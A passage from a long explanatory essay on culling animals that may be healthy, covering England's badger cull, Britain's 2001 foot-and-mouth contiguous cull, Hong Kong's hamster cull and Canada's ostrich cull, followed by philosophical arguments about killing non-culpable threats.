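This is weak evidence that free shooting had become humane. Even if one badger in ten escaped wounded, observers watching 15 shootings would have about a one in five chance of seeing none do so. For unobserved shootings, Natural England relied on contractors to report their own mistakes. The published figures omit how long each badger took to die, which was the expert panel's main measure.

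### How many badgers died, and how many had TB

The cull grew quickly after 2015. Natural England licensed seven new areas in 2016 and between seven and eleven more in each of the next six years. With three in the Low Risk Area, the total reached 73.

By the end of 2024, contractors had killed 247,275 badgers, compared with about 11,000 killed in the trial. ShootingUK's *Badger cull ends* (2026) reports that they killed another 2,897 under intensive licences and 3,261 under supplementary ones in the final season. It also cites the Badger Trust, a charity that campaigns against culling, which counts 254,038 badgers killed since 2013.

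Officials tested only a small sample of the carcasses, mostly from a few areas. In one Gloucestershire area, APHA found TB in 24 of 131 badgers (18.3 per cent) in 2018, the first year of culling there. Four years later it found TB in 25 of 173 (14.5 per cent), a difference that could be chance. Repeated culling had not clearly lowered the share of badgers infected, though a smaller population with the same share has fewer infected badgers. The share fell much faster in the Lincolnshire cull, where APHA found TB in 6 of 80 badgers in 2021, the second year.

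If the infection rate among all the badgers culled was between the trial's average of 11.3 per cent and the 18.3 per cent found in Gloucestershire, contractors killed between 208,000 and 225,000 uninfected badgers. This estimate is rough because infection varies from place to place and post-mortems miss some cases.

The cull's effect on the national population is less clear. Eight animal welfare and wildlife groups, quoted in Webb's *Cull plea issued as bTB licences expire* (2026), say England lost more than half its badgers. Defra's *Badger Culling Policy in England* (2026) cites early results from a national survey, which found active setts in 64 per cent of the squares surveyed in the High Risk Area and 55 per cent in the Low Risk Area. Defra concludes that badgers remain widespread and stable. The results support the claim that badgers are widespread, but an active sett may hold two badgers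 or ten, so these figures do not show how many are left.

### What the cull cost

Defra's *Government badger control costs 2025* (2026) lists the government's annual spending on licensing, monitoring and advice, which totals £24.9 million from 2014 to 2025, or about £100 for each badger killed. That excludes policing, which cost £1.33 million in 2025, more than all the other government costs that year. Policing the first Gloucestershire cull, which drew protesters, cost £1.7 million, or about £1,800 per badger.

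Farmers paid for the killing itself, and the government's figures do not include their costs, so it is hard to say whether the cull was good value. TB costs taxpayers in England about £100 million a year and farmers perhaps another £75 million, according to Godfray and colleagues, so even a small reduction in disease could repay the state's share. But *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle*, which used results from the trial, estimated that culling an area of 150 km² would cost between 2 and 3.5 times as much as it saved. Free shooting made culling cheaper, but it is unclear whether the cost fell enough for the cull to pay for itself.

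### The Welsh judgment

The Welsh Government planned its cull under a different law, section 21 of the Animal Health Act 1981. The section lets ministers order the destruction of wild animals in an area if the animals are passing a disease to other animals there and killing them is necessary to eliminate or substantially reduce that disease.

In 2009 Welsh ministers made an order covering the whole of Wales, although they intended to cull only in a pilot area in the west. The Badger Trust lost its first challenge, but in July 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed the order in *Badger Trust v Welsh Ministers*.

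The main error was that ministers had consulted and gathered evidence only on a cull in the pilot area, so they had no basis for deciding that killing badgers was necessary in the rest of Wales. Denmark's order to kill mink outside the infected zones had a similar weakness, though Danish law gave no power at all to make that order.

The judges also criticised the ministers' reasoning on two other points, though they did not all agree on every point. Ministers had counted any more than trivial reduction in TB as "substantial", which was too low a threshold. They had also failed to weigh the expected benefit against the harm of killing the badgers. Meeting the two conditions allowed ministers to cull but did not oblige them to, so this weighing was a separate step, similar to the balance step of the proportionality test.

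The judgment left ministers free to try again with a narrower order. But after an election, a new Welsh administration reviewed the science and in 2012 chose to vaccinate badgers instead.

### Why the English challenges failed

The English cull was easier to defend because the 1992 Act requires only that a licence be intended to prevent the spread of disease, and sets no minimum for how much the disease must fall.

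In 2012 the Badger Trust argued that a cull could not have that purpose if it was likely to increase TB on neighbouring land. The High Court disagreed because a cull might make TB worse in one place and still reduce its spread overall, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. In 2014 the Trust argued that ministers had to keep an independent panel before extending the cull. It lost because ministers had never clearly promised to keep one. In 2018 the ecologist Tom Langton challenged supplementary culling, which the trial had not tested. The court again ruled for the government, which had relied on advice from its chief vet and scientists.

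Farmers lost in court too. In 2019 ministers told Natural England not to allow a cull in Derbyshire, and the National Farmers' Union (NFU) failed to get that decision overturned. The judges in these cases considered whether the government had acted within its powers and followed a fair process, not whether culling worked, so new scientific evidence was of limited use to either side.

The last major court case concerned 26 supplementary licences that Natural England approved in May 2024, nine of them for areas that had not had one before. The agency's own director of science had advised that more of these licences were not justified, according to a statement in the Badger Trust's *Natural England Fails Badgers Again* (2025). The Trust and Wild Justice, another campaign group, went to court over an internal briefing note. According to the note, refusing the licences could damage relations with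 Defra and farmers, expose the agency to compensation claims and lead to redundancies.

Solicitors Journal's *Wild Justice v Natural England* (2026) explains why the case failed. In November 2025, witness evidence established that the official who approved the licences had never opened the note. The campaigners accepted this, but asked the court to declare that the note's contents would have been irrelevant if he had relied on them. In June 2026 the judge, Mr Justice Fordham, refused because the question was hypothetical.

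The campaigners did gain a concession from Natural England, which had first argued that it could lawfully consider all five disputed factors but eventually accepted that four were irrelevant. Vet Times' *Long-running legal battle over badger culling with both sides claiming success* (2026) reports that each side claimed victory. By then, all 26 licences had expired.

### Badgers or cattle?

Farmers who support culling say a herd cannot stay clear of TB if infected badgers keep bringing it back. They already must test their cattle, accept restrictions on selling them and send infected ones to slaughter, while nearby badgers remain a risk. In FarmingUK's *Cattle TB vaccine moves closer after six-year trial*, the NFU's deputy president, Paul Tompkins, argues that farmers need every proven tool, including "very targeted wildlife control where needed". Many vets also supported culling as part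 of a wider programme, although their association objected to free shooting.

Godfray and colleagues say that the argument over badgers has distracted from measures that farmers control. Few farmers have adopted even the cheap ways of keeping badgers away from cattle, and many still buy animals from herds with a high risk of TB. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that culling was useless, because a farmer who had done everything right could still have infected badgers nearby.

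The Badger Trust and its allies argue that the government should have concentrated on cattle from the start. Most transmission is between cattle, and the standard skin test misses some infected animals, which then remain in herds that are officially free of TB. FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026) describes recent research on British dairy farms that found TB antibodies in milk from almost one in five such herds. The result suggests that hidden infection may be common, although antibodies do not prove that a herd has an active infection.

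The counterargument is that badgers still cause some infections in cattle. Better cattle testing will find those infected cows sooner but will not stop badgers from infecting more. Some opponents of the cull have also overstated their case. Webb reports that the eight groups claimed a review commissioned by Defra had conceded there was "no significant reduction" in disease during the cull. If they meant the review by Godfray and colleagues, their claim conflicts with its summary, which describes an encouraging fall in herd breakdowns since 2017.

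### Testing and vaccinating instead

Better cattle testing is the least controversial alternative. Vets in continental Europe use a version of the skin test that finds more infected cattle than the British one but wrongly identifies more healthy cattle as infected. Godfray and colleagues favour a more sensitive test in the High Risk and Edge Areas, probably the continental one. They also want the interferon gamma blood test to be compulsory after confirmed breakdowns, because its use has fallen sharply in recent years. Both changes would initially increase the number of recorded breakdowns, and farmers would lose more cattle before they saw any benefit.

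A cattle vaccine would help prevent infection. BCG, the TB vaccine long used in people, gives cattle partial protection, but existing tests often come back positive for vaccinated animals. Vets would then struggle to tell which cattle were infected, and other countries might refuse to buy British cattle or dairy products. Researchers are therefore developing a DIVA test, which distinguishes infected animals from vaccinated ones.

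The DIVA test has to be extremely accurate because vets will use it on whole herds. Even if it correctly cleared 99.5 per cent of uninfected cattle, it would wrongly identify an average of one animal as infected in a healthy herd of 200, and nearly two thirds of such herds would have at least one false positive.

In July 2026 the animal health agency finished field trials of the vaccine and test on 736 cattle at 11 farms. The medicines regulator already has an application for the vaccine, but the one for the DIVA test is not due until 2028. International recognition must follow, so the government's 2030 target looks hard to meet. Godfray and colleagues suggest that vaccination could begin earlier in dairy herds with recurring TB.

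Badger vaccination has been available since 2010, but only on a small scale. Vaccinators must trap each badger to inject it. The vaccine does not cure badgers that already have TB, so infection fades only as those animals die. Some estimates suggest that clearing TB from badgers this way would take more than a decade.

In 2025, 4,080 badgers were vaccinated in England, according to Brown in *Over 4,000 badgers vaccinated across England in 2025*, while contractors killed nearly 20,000 a year on average during the cull. Landowners have to agree to take part in vaccination. In the two original pilot areas, the government's vaccination programme covered 92 of 311 km² in Gloucestershire and 105 of 256 km² in Somerset.

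A new Badger Vaccination Field Force is supposed to increase the number of badgers vaccinated. ShootingUK's *Badger vaccination field force adds three areas* (2026) reports that the force aims to cover 70 per cent of the land in its first three areas and will expand to Staffordshire, north Oxfordshire and Devon in 2027. There is little direct evidence that vaccinating badgers reduces TB in cattle, and some of the cull's opponents criticise Defra for relying on it. Godfray and colleagues think vaccination is a realistic way to control TB in badgers, but say there is no time for large experiments before 2038, when England is due to be free of the disease. They recommend adjusting the programme as results come in.

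A compromise is to trap badgers, test them on the spot, kill the infected ones and vaccinate the rest. This would spare most of the badgers that an ordinary cull kills and, unlike vaccination, would remove infected ones immediately. But it is more complicated and expensive than vaccination alone, and infected badgers that test negative would be released and could still spread TB. Godfray and colleagues recommend exploring it on a limited scale, for example in new outbreaks.

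### How the cull ended

Labour's 2024 election manifesto called the culls ineffective. Soon after winning, the new government said it would end them before the next election, due by 2029. It left existing licences in place, so contractors kept culling for two more seasons. Defra's *Government announces TB Eradication Strategy refresh to end the badger cull* (2024) promised a survey of badger numbers and more vaccination in the meantime.

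Twenty cull areas were still active in the High Risk and Edge Areas in 2025. Their licences expired in January 2026, and under current policy Natural England cannot grant new ones there.

That left one licence in the Low Risk Area, covering 183 km² south of Carlisle in Cumbria. Natural England allowed a cull there in 2024 after a rise in cattle TB, as Farmers Weekly's *Badger culling set to end in Cumbria’s Area 73* reports. On 10 June 2026 the farming minister, Angela Eagle, told parliament that she expected the agency to revoke the licence, according to Hansard's *Bovine TB Control in England* (2026). Natural England has since done so, and the area is moving to vaccination.

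On the same day, a steering group of farmers, vets and scientists published a recommended strategy with almost 40 proposals. The University of Cambridge, which had a member in the group, says the strategy keeps the focus on cattle while allowing proportionate action on wildlife that poses a clear risk to them. The government formally adopted the strategy on 5 November 2026. A new board, which ministers expect to set up in 2027, will approve the first detailed plan.

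TB was falling when the cull ended. In June 2026, 3.4 per cent of English herds were under TB restrictions, down from 4.2 per cent a year earlier and a peak of 6.4 per cent in 2018, according to Defra's *Government bid to make England TB-free by 2038* (2026). The number of cattle slaughtered over the year fell by 4 per cent nationally. It rose by 4 per cent in the High Risk Area, to 16,473, but fell by more than a quarter elsewhere. The rise could reflect more infection or more thorough testing.

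Parliament has not changed the 1992 Act, so a future government could resume culling by changing its policy and inviting new applications. The NFU still wants targeted culling to be available, and Born Free questions in *Badger culling in Britain has ended* whether the end will last. Godfray and colleagues saw only a small chance of eradicating TB by 2038 unless the government acted far more urgently and spent far more.

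## What happened in other culls of healthy animals?

In 2001 Britain killed more than four million farm animals in about seven months to stop foot-and-mouth disease, and most of the farms that lost their animals were probably uninfected. Hong Kong killed about 2,000 hamsters and other small pets in January 2022 because of COVID-19, and Canada killed some 330 ostriches in November 2025 because of bird flu. In all three cases, officials had good evidence that some of the animals had carried a dangerous virus, but their reasons for killing the rest were weaker. Scientists still dispute whether killing the animals on neighbouring farms helped in Britain, the evidence in Hong Kong implicated only one kind of hamster, and Canada's decision depended partly on export rules.

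### Britain's contiguous cull

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and goats, and a country that has it loses much of its export trade in livestock and meat. When a laboratory confirmed it in Essex on 20 February 2001, at least 57 farms already had the virus, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Sheep, in which the signs are hard to spot, had spread it across the country.

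The government banned livestock movements nationwide on 23 February. Vets killed the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms that had been exposed to the infection in some identifiable way. In mid-March the government added a cull of sheep, goats and pigs within 3 km of infected farms in parts of Cumbria and south-west Scotland. On 23 March it announced the contiguous cull, in which vets were to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on every neighbouring farm within 48. Like Denmark's zone 2, the policy treated closeness to an infected farm as a sign of exposure.

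Mathematical models of how the virus spread between farms led to the contiguous cull. In the version that Tildesley and colleagues later adapted, the rate at which one farm infects another depends on the first farm's infectiousness, the second's susceptibility, and the distance between them. Infectiousness and susceptibility rise with the number of cattle and sheep, but not proportionally. Infection is partly random in the model, so modellers simulate the epidemic many times under each policy and compare how many farms lose their animals.

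Officials attributed 78 per cent of cases to spread within 3 km, so distance mattered most for the policy. Neighbouring farms were therefore the most likely to have hidden infections, and waiting for signs of disease would give them time to infect others.

In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), Alex Donaldson, who was responsible for the Pirbright animal disease laboratory during the outbreak, describes how the decision came about. He recalls that modellers who met on 21 March believed the outbreak was out of control. That evening Roy Anderson of Imperial College London said on television that it would not peak for many weeks. Two days later David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, announced the 24-hour and 48-hour targets.

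### How many of the farms were infected

Nobody knows exactly how many farms lost their animals in the contiguous cull, because officials did not record it consistently. Tildesley and colleagues count 5,312 farms culled as neighbours, dangerous contacts or similar cases, and another 3,260 in the 3 km cull and other local culls.

Few of these farms seem to have had the virus. In the summer of 2001 a minister, Lord Whitty, gave parliament test results for 239 contiguous farms. Hansard, the official record of parliament, lists 28 positive, 189 negative and 22 still awaited, so about 13 per cent of the known results were positive. More than 100,000 animals died on the farms that tested negative. Whitty pointed out that tests can miss infections that are very recent or in their later stages. The 239 farms were also a small share of the total.

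Owners' appeals against culls provide a second source of evidence. Hansard (2001) records 127 such cases known to the ministry's headquarters, 104 of them on contiguous farms. In 15 per cent of the 127, officials later told the owner that the animals were infected. This is close to the laboratory figure of 13 per cent, although owners probably appealed more often when their animals looked healthy.

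Other figures for the share of farms infected are lower. Laboratories tested 396 dangerous contacts and 248 farms where vets had killed animals on suspicion, and found the virus on only one, according to a corrected answer in Hansard. This probably understates infection, because the answer covers farms "currently classified" in those categories, and officials may have moved farms that tested positive to the infected list. Tildesley and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that the infected share of pre-emptively culled farms could be as low as a few per cent. If 3 to 13 per cent were infected, about 7,500 to 8,300 of the 8,570 farms were not.

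### The alternatives in 2001

Many vets wanted to judge each neighbouring farm separately. In Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous culling discord*, Dick Sibley, president of the British Cattle Veterinary Association, argued that any competent vet could assess the risk and that doing so would save animals without weakening disease control. The main practical obstacle was a shortage of vets, and the Chief Veterinary Officer later admitted that the ministry "simply ran out of vets" at the height of the outbreak.

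Laboratory tests were too slow to confirm or rule out infection within 48 hours. International rules required methods that could take two to four days, because the laboratory often had to grow the virus in cells first. Faster tests existed, but their results did not count as proof of infection under the rules.

A month into the contiguous cull, the government moved closer to the vets' position. From 26 April it spared cattle that showed no signs of disease on farms with good precautions against infection. On 24 May it replaced the 3 km cull in Cumbria with blood tests. By then it had far more vets and there were far fewer new cases, so the same policy may not have been workable in March.

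Vaccination was the other main alternative. According to Donaldson, King's scientific advisers unanimously supported vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria and letting them live. The government began planning a vaccination programme but dropped it because farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers did not support it enough.

### The dispute over the models

In *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006) criticised a policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". Paul Kitching and Donaldson, the two Pirbright experts among King's advisers, had opposed the contiguous cull at the time, so they were not neutral, and neither were the modellers who later defended it.

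Donaldson objects mainly to the biology in the Imperial College model. Cattle, sheep and pigs give off very different amounts of virus and need different doses to become infected, but the model ignored which species a farm kept. It also assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once and that the herd then gave off the maximum amount of virus until it was culled. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger from a newly infected farm. *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, a 2007 modelling study, still treats spread within a farm as practically instantaneous.

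The other objection is that the contiguous cull started too late to have caused the epidemic's turning point. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, concluded that the movement ban and traditional culling had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. New cases peaked on 30 March, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis*, and the contiguous cull had started only on 27 March or, by Donaldson's account, 29 March. Most farms reported on 30 March must have caught the virus before the policy could affect them.

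The contiguous cull could still have shortened the rest of the epidemic, and the modellers claim that it did. Tildesley and colleagues, some of whom had modelled the outbreak in 2001, simulated it with different versions of the contiguous cull and kept the other culls at their 2001 levels.

| Contiguous culling | Average number of farms losing animals | 95% interval | Average duration in days |
|---|---|---|---|
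| None | 13,145 | 9,499 to 16,188 | 346 |
| Some neighbours, lowest-risk first | 11,405 | 9,105 to 13,186 | 234 |
| Some neighbours, at random | 10,413 | 8,504 to 11,796 | 208 |
| All neighbours | 9,223 | 7,525 to 11,040 | 195 |
| Actual epidemic | 10,598 | – | 220 |

The actual policy fell between culling farms at random and culling the lowest-risk farms first, because vets mostly killed sheep on small farms although cattle farms posed a greater risk. On these figures, the contiguous cull saved between 1,700 and 2,700 farms on average, and better targeting would have saved another 1,000 to 2,000. Much of the benefit came from reducing the number of susceptible farms, so the policy could work in the model even though few of the culled farms were infected.

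The benefit also depended on where an outbreak began. With prompt culling, an outbreak starting in Devon led to the loss of an average of 1,029 farms without contiguous culling and 469 with it. In Surrey, where livestock are sparser, the averages were 30 and 32. So even if the model is right, a national rule was unnecessary in some places.

The simulations are a serious reply to the critics, but they can't settle the dispute. Nobody ran a randomised comparison like the badger trial, so the epidemic without contiguous culling can only be modelled. Mansley and colleagues report that the epidemic ended after the government tightened movement restrictions and farm hygiene. If those measures helped to end it, a model that attributes their effect to culling will overstate what culling achieved. The University of Warwick, where some of the modellers worked, also predicted a much larger and longer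 outbreak if vets had killed animals only on infected farms. That comparison is less useful, because the critics also accepted the killing of dangerous contacts.

The evidence best supports a modest benefit from the contiguous cull in the areas with the most livestock, but not the belief in March 2001 that only this cull could bring the epidemic under control.

### Was the contiguous cull legal?

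The Animal Health Act 1981 let ministers kill animals that had foot-and-mouth disease or might have it, animals that had been in contact with those, and animals that seemed to have been "in any way exposed" to infection. According to Hansard (2002), the government relied on those powers for the contiguous cull and accepted that the Act gave it no others. Some academic lawyers argued that these powers did not authorise the cull.

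The wording is broad enough that an animal a few metres from an infected herd could well count as exposed. But a shared boundary can be miles from the nearest infected animal, so a rule that automatically covered every neighbour was harder to defend than a vet's judgement about one farm. Still, the British government had an arguable legal basis, whereas Denmark had none for killing mink outside its zones.

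Ministers then asked parliament for wider powers. In February 2002 Lord Whitty described the disease-control parts of a new bill as "adding to and strengthening existing legislation" (Hansard, 2002). The resulting Animal Health Act 2002 let ministers have any animal killed if they thought it necessary to stop foot-and-mouth disease from spreading, whether or not the animal had been exposed.

### Hong Kong's hamsters

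In January 2022 a pet shop worker in Hong Kong was found to have the Delta variant of SARS-CoV-2. *SARS-CoV-2 in animals* reports that 7 of 69 swabs from hamsters later tested positive. On 17 January investigators took 511 swabs at the warehouse that supplied the shop, 137 from hamsters and 374 from rabbits, chinchillas, guinea pigs and mice. Only one swab, from a Syrian hamster, was positive.

The government then ordered the killing of about 2,000 hamsters and other small pets, and asked people who had recently bought hamsters to hand them in. It had good reason to worry about Syrian hamsters. *Compellingly high SARS-CoV-2 susceptibility of Golden Syrian hamsters suggests multiple zoonotic infections* explains that laboratories used them to study COVID-19 because they catch the virus easily and pass it to each other by contact and through the air. Infected mink had also passed the virus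 back to people. But officials did not yet know whether the shop's hamsters had infected the worker or the worker had infected them.

Yen and colleagues investigated this in a genetic study that *SARS-CoV-2 in animals* summarises. They tested more hamsters for the virus and for antibodies, and compared the viruses' genomes. If the worker had brought the virus into the shop, the hamsters' viruses should have descended from a strain already spreading among people in Hong Kong. The genomes instead suggested that the hamsters had been infected before they were imported.

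Eight of the 16 Syrian hamsters sampled in the shop and seven of the 12 in the warehouse had evidence of infection. Five of those seven warehouse hamsters had antibodies but no detectable virus, so they had probably recovered. None of the dwarf hamsters had evidence of infection.

Investigators eventually linked 82 human cases to the outbreak, most of them probably caught from other people. *Co-circulation of two SARS-CoV-2 variant strains within imported pet hamsters* describes one chain in which the worker had contact with a customer, three of the customer's relatives caught the virus, and they passed it to seven more people. Killing the hamsters could not stop this chain, though it could prevent new ones. Within weeks, a wave of the Omicron variant, spread by people, had caused far more infections than the pet trade.

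The later evidence therefore supported the government's suspicion of Syrian hamsters but gave little support for killing the other species. If even 1 per cent of the rabbits, chinchillas, guinea pigs and mice in the warehouse had carried detectable virus, the chance of getting 374 negative swabs would have been about 2 per cent.

The obvious alternative was to isolate the animals and test them repeatedly. This would have been fairly easy for the rabbits and chinchillas, but much harder for a warehouse with more than a thousand hamsters, where a single round of swabs could miss infections, the virus could keep spreading between cages, and the staff who fed the animals could catch it. Hamsters already in people's homes were a smaller risk, because each had few other animals to infect and its owners could have stayed at home until tests were clear. No court is known to have ruled on the cull.

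### Canada's ostriches

Universal Ostrich Farms kept about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens in British Columbia, around a pond that wild ducks visited. Ostriches began to fall ill in December 2024, within a week of many ducks landing there. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment (2025), 25 to 30 ostriches died over three weeks, and the owners did not report the deaths, though the law required them to. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency learned of the deaths from an anonymous tip.

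On 31 December samples from two carcasses tested positive for bird flu, later confirmed as the H5N1 strain. Forty-one minutes after the first result, an inspector ordered the owners to dispose of the whole flock by 1 February. After one positive test, the agency's policy required the inspector to condemn every susceptible bird in the same epidemiological unit, a group with the same likelihood of exposure. The whole flock counted as one unit because staff and equipment had been moving between the pens.

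The owners asked the agency to spare at least some of the ostriches. A committee considered testing the birds further and killing only selected ones, but rejected that option on 10 January. The owners say the last of 69 deaths occurred on 15 January. Later that month they asked for more tests, and the agency refused again.

The agency had real health reasons for the policy. Infected ostriches can shed virus while looking healthy, and the agency had evidence that the virus might acquire mutations in ostriches that help it infect mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but nearly half of the roughly 900 people known to have caught it in recent decades died. The virus can also survive for months in cold, wet ground.

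The other reason for the cull was trade. Under WOAH's rules, a country that kills its infected flocks can regain disease-free status 28 days after it finishes. A country that does not kill them must go 12 months without a detection in poultry. Canada was still exporting poultry from outside its outbreak zones, and the agency feared that trading partners would stop accepting those zones if it made an exception, even for ostriches that tested clean.

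The owners lost in the Federal Court in May 2025 and in the Federal Court of Appeal in August. The appeal judges expressed sympathy but said their task was to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably, even if they might have chosen differently. Canada's Health of Animals Act allows the government to kill animals merely suspected of infection or exposure, and courts had upheld blanket policies under it since the 1990s. The judges also refused to choose between competing scientific opinions, because parliament had given that job to the agency.

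The lower court had said the Act gave the government only two options, to treat animals or to destroy them. The agency conceded that it might have others, and the appeal judges agreed that the lower court was wrong. Waiting and testing may therefore have been lawful. The owners still lost because the agency had considered more selective approaches and given reasons for rejecting them.

The owners wanted the appeal judges to consider evidence that the flock had recovered. The judges declined, because a court normally reviews a decision on the evidence available when officials made it, and told the owners to ask the agency to reconsider. They also noted, fairly, that the owners' evidence was not independent scientific proof, but the owners could hardly provide such proof when the agency had refused to test the birds.

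On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the case, which allowed the cull of about 330 ostriches to proceed, according to *SCC Gives Green Light for Cull of Ostriches at BC Ostrich Farm* (Cassels, 2025). The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) announced that it would go ahead, and killed the flock that month. In *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull* (2025), the lawyer Sara Blake calls the result inevitable because courts do not review whether government policy is wise. The rulings therefore show that the cull was lawful but leave open whether it was necessary.

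The case for killing the ostriches was much stronger in January than in November. In January birds were still dying, and a quick cull could have removed the virus before it spread further. By November almost ten months had passed since the last reported death. The birds might still have carried the virus, or caught it again from the ducks, but the agency had no recent test results to show whether they had. Testing the birds during the court case would have given the agency more information without delaying the cull, which court orders were already preventing.

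| Cull | Evidence of infection | Main alternatives rejected | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2001 | Infection on perhaps 3 to 13 per cent of the farms culled pre-emptively | Farm-by-farm assessment by vets; vaccination | Government relaxed the policy after a month; parliament widened the law in 2002 |
| Hong Kong, 2022 | Strong for Syrian hamsters; no positive swabs from other species at the warehouse | Isolation and repeated testing | No known court ruling; genetic study came after the cull |
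| Canada, 2025 | Two positive carcasses and 69 reported deaths; no later tests of the survivors | Further testing and selective culling | Two courts found the decision reasonable; the Supreme Court refused to hear the case |

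## May animals be killed for a danger they did not choose?

Killing a blameless animal to protect people is fairly easy to justify if the animal is infected, but much harder if it is healthy and far from any outbreak, because it then endangers nobody. Philosophers have long argued about a similar difference between people, and their arguments help to explain why Denmark's cull needed a stronger justification in zone 3 than in zone 1.

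### The falling man

Suppose you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, which will send him past the deck to his death on the road below. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, argues that you may do so. The man is a non-culpable threat, a being that endangers others without being at fault. Her argument has four steps:

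1. You have a right that the man not kill you.
2. If he lands on you, he will violate that right, although he is not at fault and is not even doing anything.
3. Someone who will otherwise violate your right not to be killed has no right that you not kill him.
4. You may therefore kill him if you have to, and so may anyone else who wants to protect you.

The fourth step matters for culls, because a government that orders one is protecting other people and not itself.

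Thomson sets limits on self-defense. You may not kill an attacker if shouting at him would be enough, or if he only wants your wallet. You also may not kill a bystander to save your own life. Suppose a gunman is shooting at you and your only escape is across a bridge that can hold only one person. You may not push the man already on the bridge off it, because he has nothing to do with the danger and so keeps his right not to be killed.

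The main objection is that falling on people does not violate their rights. A right places a requirement on others, and it makes no sense to require anything of a boulder, a charging tiger or a man in mid-air. Jeff McMahan (2005) concludes in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that the falling man would harm you but not wrong you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a possible reply, that only moral agents, beings that can understand and follow moral rules, can violate rights, and that the man is still a moral agent even when he can't control where he lands. This reply may save Thomson's view of the falling man, but it does not apply to animals. A mink is never a moral agent, so if it has a right not to be killed, it cannot lose that right by threatening to violate someone else's.

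Michael Otsuka's "Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense" (1994) denies that you may kill someone like the falling man. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, restates the argument using three cases:

- A runaway trolley is about to kill you. You can destroy it with a grenade, but the blast will also kill a person lying beside the track.
- The person is trapped inside the trolley, and the grenade will kill them there.
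- There is no trolley, and the person's own falling body is about to kill you.

Otsuka thinks it is wrong to kill a person beside a trolley track, and just as wrong if that person is inside the trolley. He sees no important difference between being trapped in a trolley and being trapped in a falling body. If he is right, killing a falling man is as bad as killing a bystander.

The argument also works in reverse. Most people feel sure that you may stop the falling man, so if he is no different from the person beside the track, perhaps you may throw the grenade after all. Otsuka raised this objection himself, in a passage quoted in the Crooked Timber blog post *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*.

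*Refuting Otsuka's Moral Equivalence Thesis* (Smith 2023) defends Helen Frowe's objection that killing the falling man is unlike killing a bystander for food. A starving cannibal benefits from the bystander's presence, whereas you would be perfectly safe if the falling man did not exist. Otsuka replies with another of Thomson's cases, in which a subway train is coming and you can escape only by squeezing into an alcove and crushing the person inside. Here too you would be safe if the person were not there, yet crushing them seems wrong.

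Jonathan Quong would answer that people have a claim to the space they occupy because they direct their own lives. Otsuka points out that crushing a two-year-old would be at least as wrong, though a child that young hardly directs its own life. The example is relevant to animals because it suggests that a being can have moral protection without being able to make plans or claim rights.

McMahan agrees with Otsuka about the falling man. He argues that a person is liable to be killed only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, though they need not be at fault. Killing someone who is liable does not wrong them. Suppose a careful driver's well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. The driver is liable, because he chose to drive and knew that cars occasionally go out of control. But if a man is about to make a call on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a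 bomb, he is not liable, because he could not have foreseen the danger.

Critics object that this gives too much weight to tiny differences in foresight. The driver had almost no reason to expect an accident, and the pedestrian also knew that walking near traffic was risky. It seems harsh to let so small a difference decide who dies. The objection hardly matters for mink, because they have no such foresight. McMahan mentions that a person who goes out in public may be carrying flu without symptoms and could fatally infect a baby or a very old person. One could hold that person slightly responsible, because people know this can happen, but nobody could hold a mink with the coronavirus even slightly responsible.

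None of these arguments shows that an infected mink has lost any protection it had, but killing the animal may still be right. Most people would shoot a tiger charging at a child, and their reason would be that the child's life matters more, not that the tiger had given up its rights.

### An infected mink, a nearby mink and a distant one

An infected mink in November 2020 was like the falling man, since people would have been safer if it had not been there. It was even more like the person trapped inside the trolley, because the danger was the virus it carried.

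The comparison with the falling man makes the mink look more dangerous than it was. He will certainly kill you, whereas an infected mink might infect nobody and can recover. If isolating infected herds had worked, killing the animals would have been unnecessary and therefore wrong, just as it is wrong to shoot an attacker you could scare off. But by October isolation had failed and many people were catching mink viruses, which was a good reason to kill infected herds.

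A mink on a nearby farm might already have been infected, might have been about to catch the virus, or might never have caught it. Thomson leaves open what you may do to someone who will probably, but not certainly, harm you. McMahan discusses a villain who tries to shoot you with a gun that neither of you knows is empty. Some philosophers would say that killing him is unjustified, because he was harmless, but excusable, because you had every reason to think he was dangerous. Others would say that your reasonable belief justifies killing him.

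Officials who clear a whole zone cannot defend every death in this way, because they have not made a mistake about each animal. They know that some of the animals are probably harmless, but not which ones. They are more like someone who throws a grenade at an attacker and knowingly kills an innocent person standing next to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing the innocent person needs a separate and much stronger justification than killing the attacker. The case for killing the nearby mink therefore depends on how many were likely to be infected and how strong the evidence was.

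A healthy mink far from any outbreak was closer to a bystander. Thomson counts someone as clearly a bystander if they have no causal part in the danger, and such a mink had played no part in the human infections of 2020. But SSI worried that it would play a part later, because the breeding animals would produce millions of susceptible kits by the following summer.

But an animal that might become a threat is not a threat yet. A mink on a distant farm was like the fat man eating his lunch on the cliff, with nobody near him now but a chance that somebody would push him off next year. The mink would become dangerous only if someone brought the virus into its shed, and it would produce susceptible kits only if a farmer let it mate. People had complete control over the mating and at least partial control over the spread of the virus.

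McMahan considers a similar case in which you can stop a murderer only by killing his mother. When she had him, she knew there was a tiny chance he would become a killer, but she is obviously not liable. A mink that a farmer puts in a cage with a mate is even less responsible for what happens to its kits.

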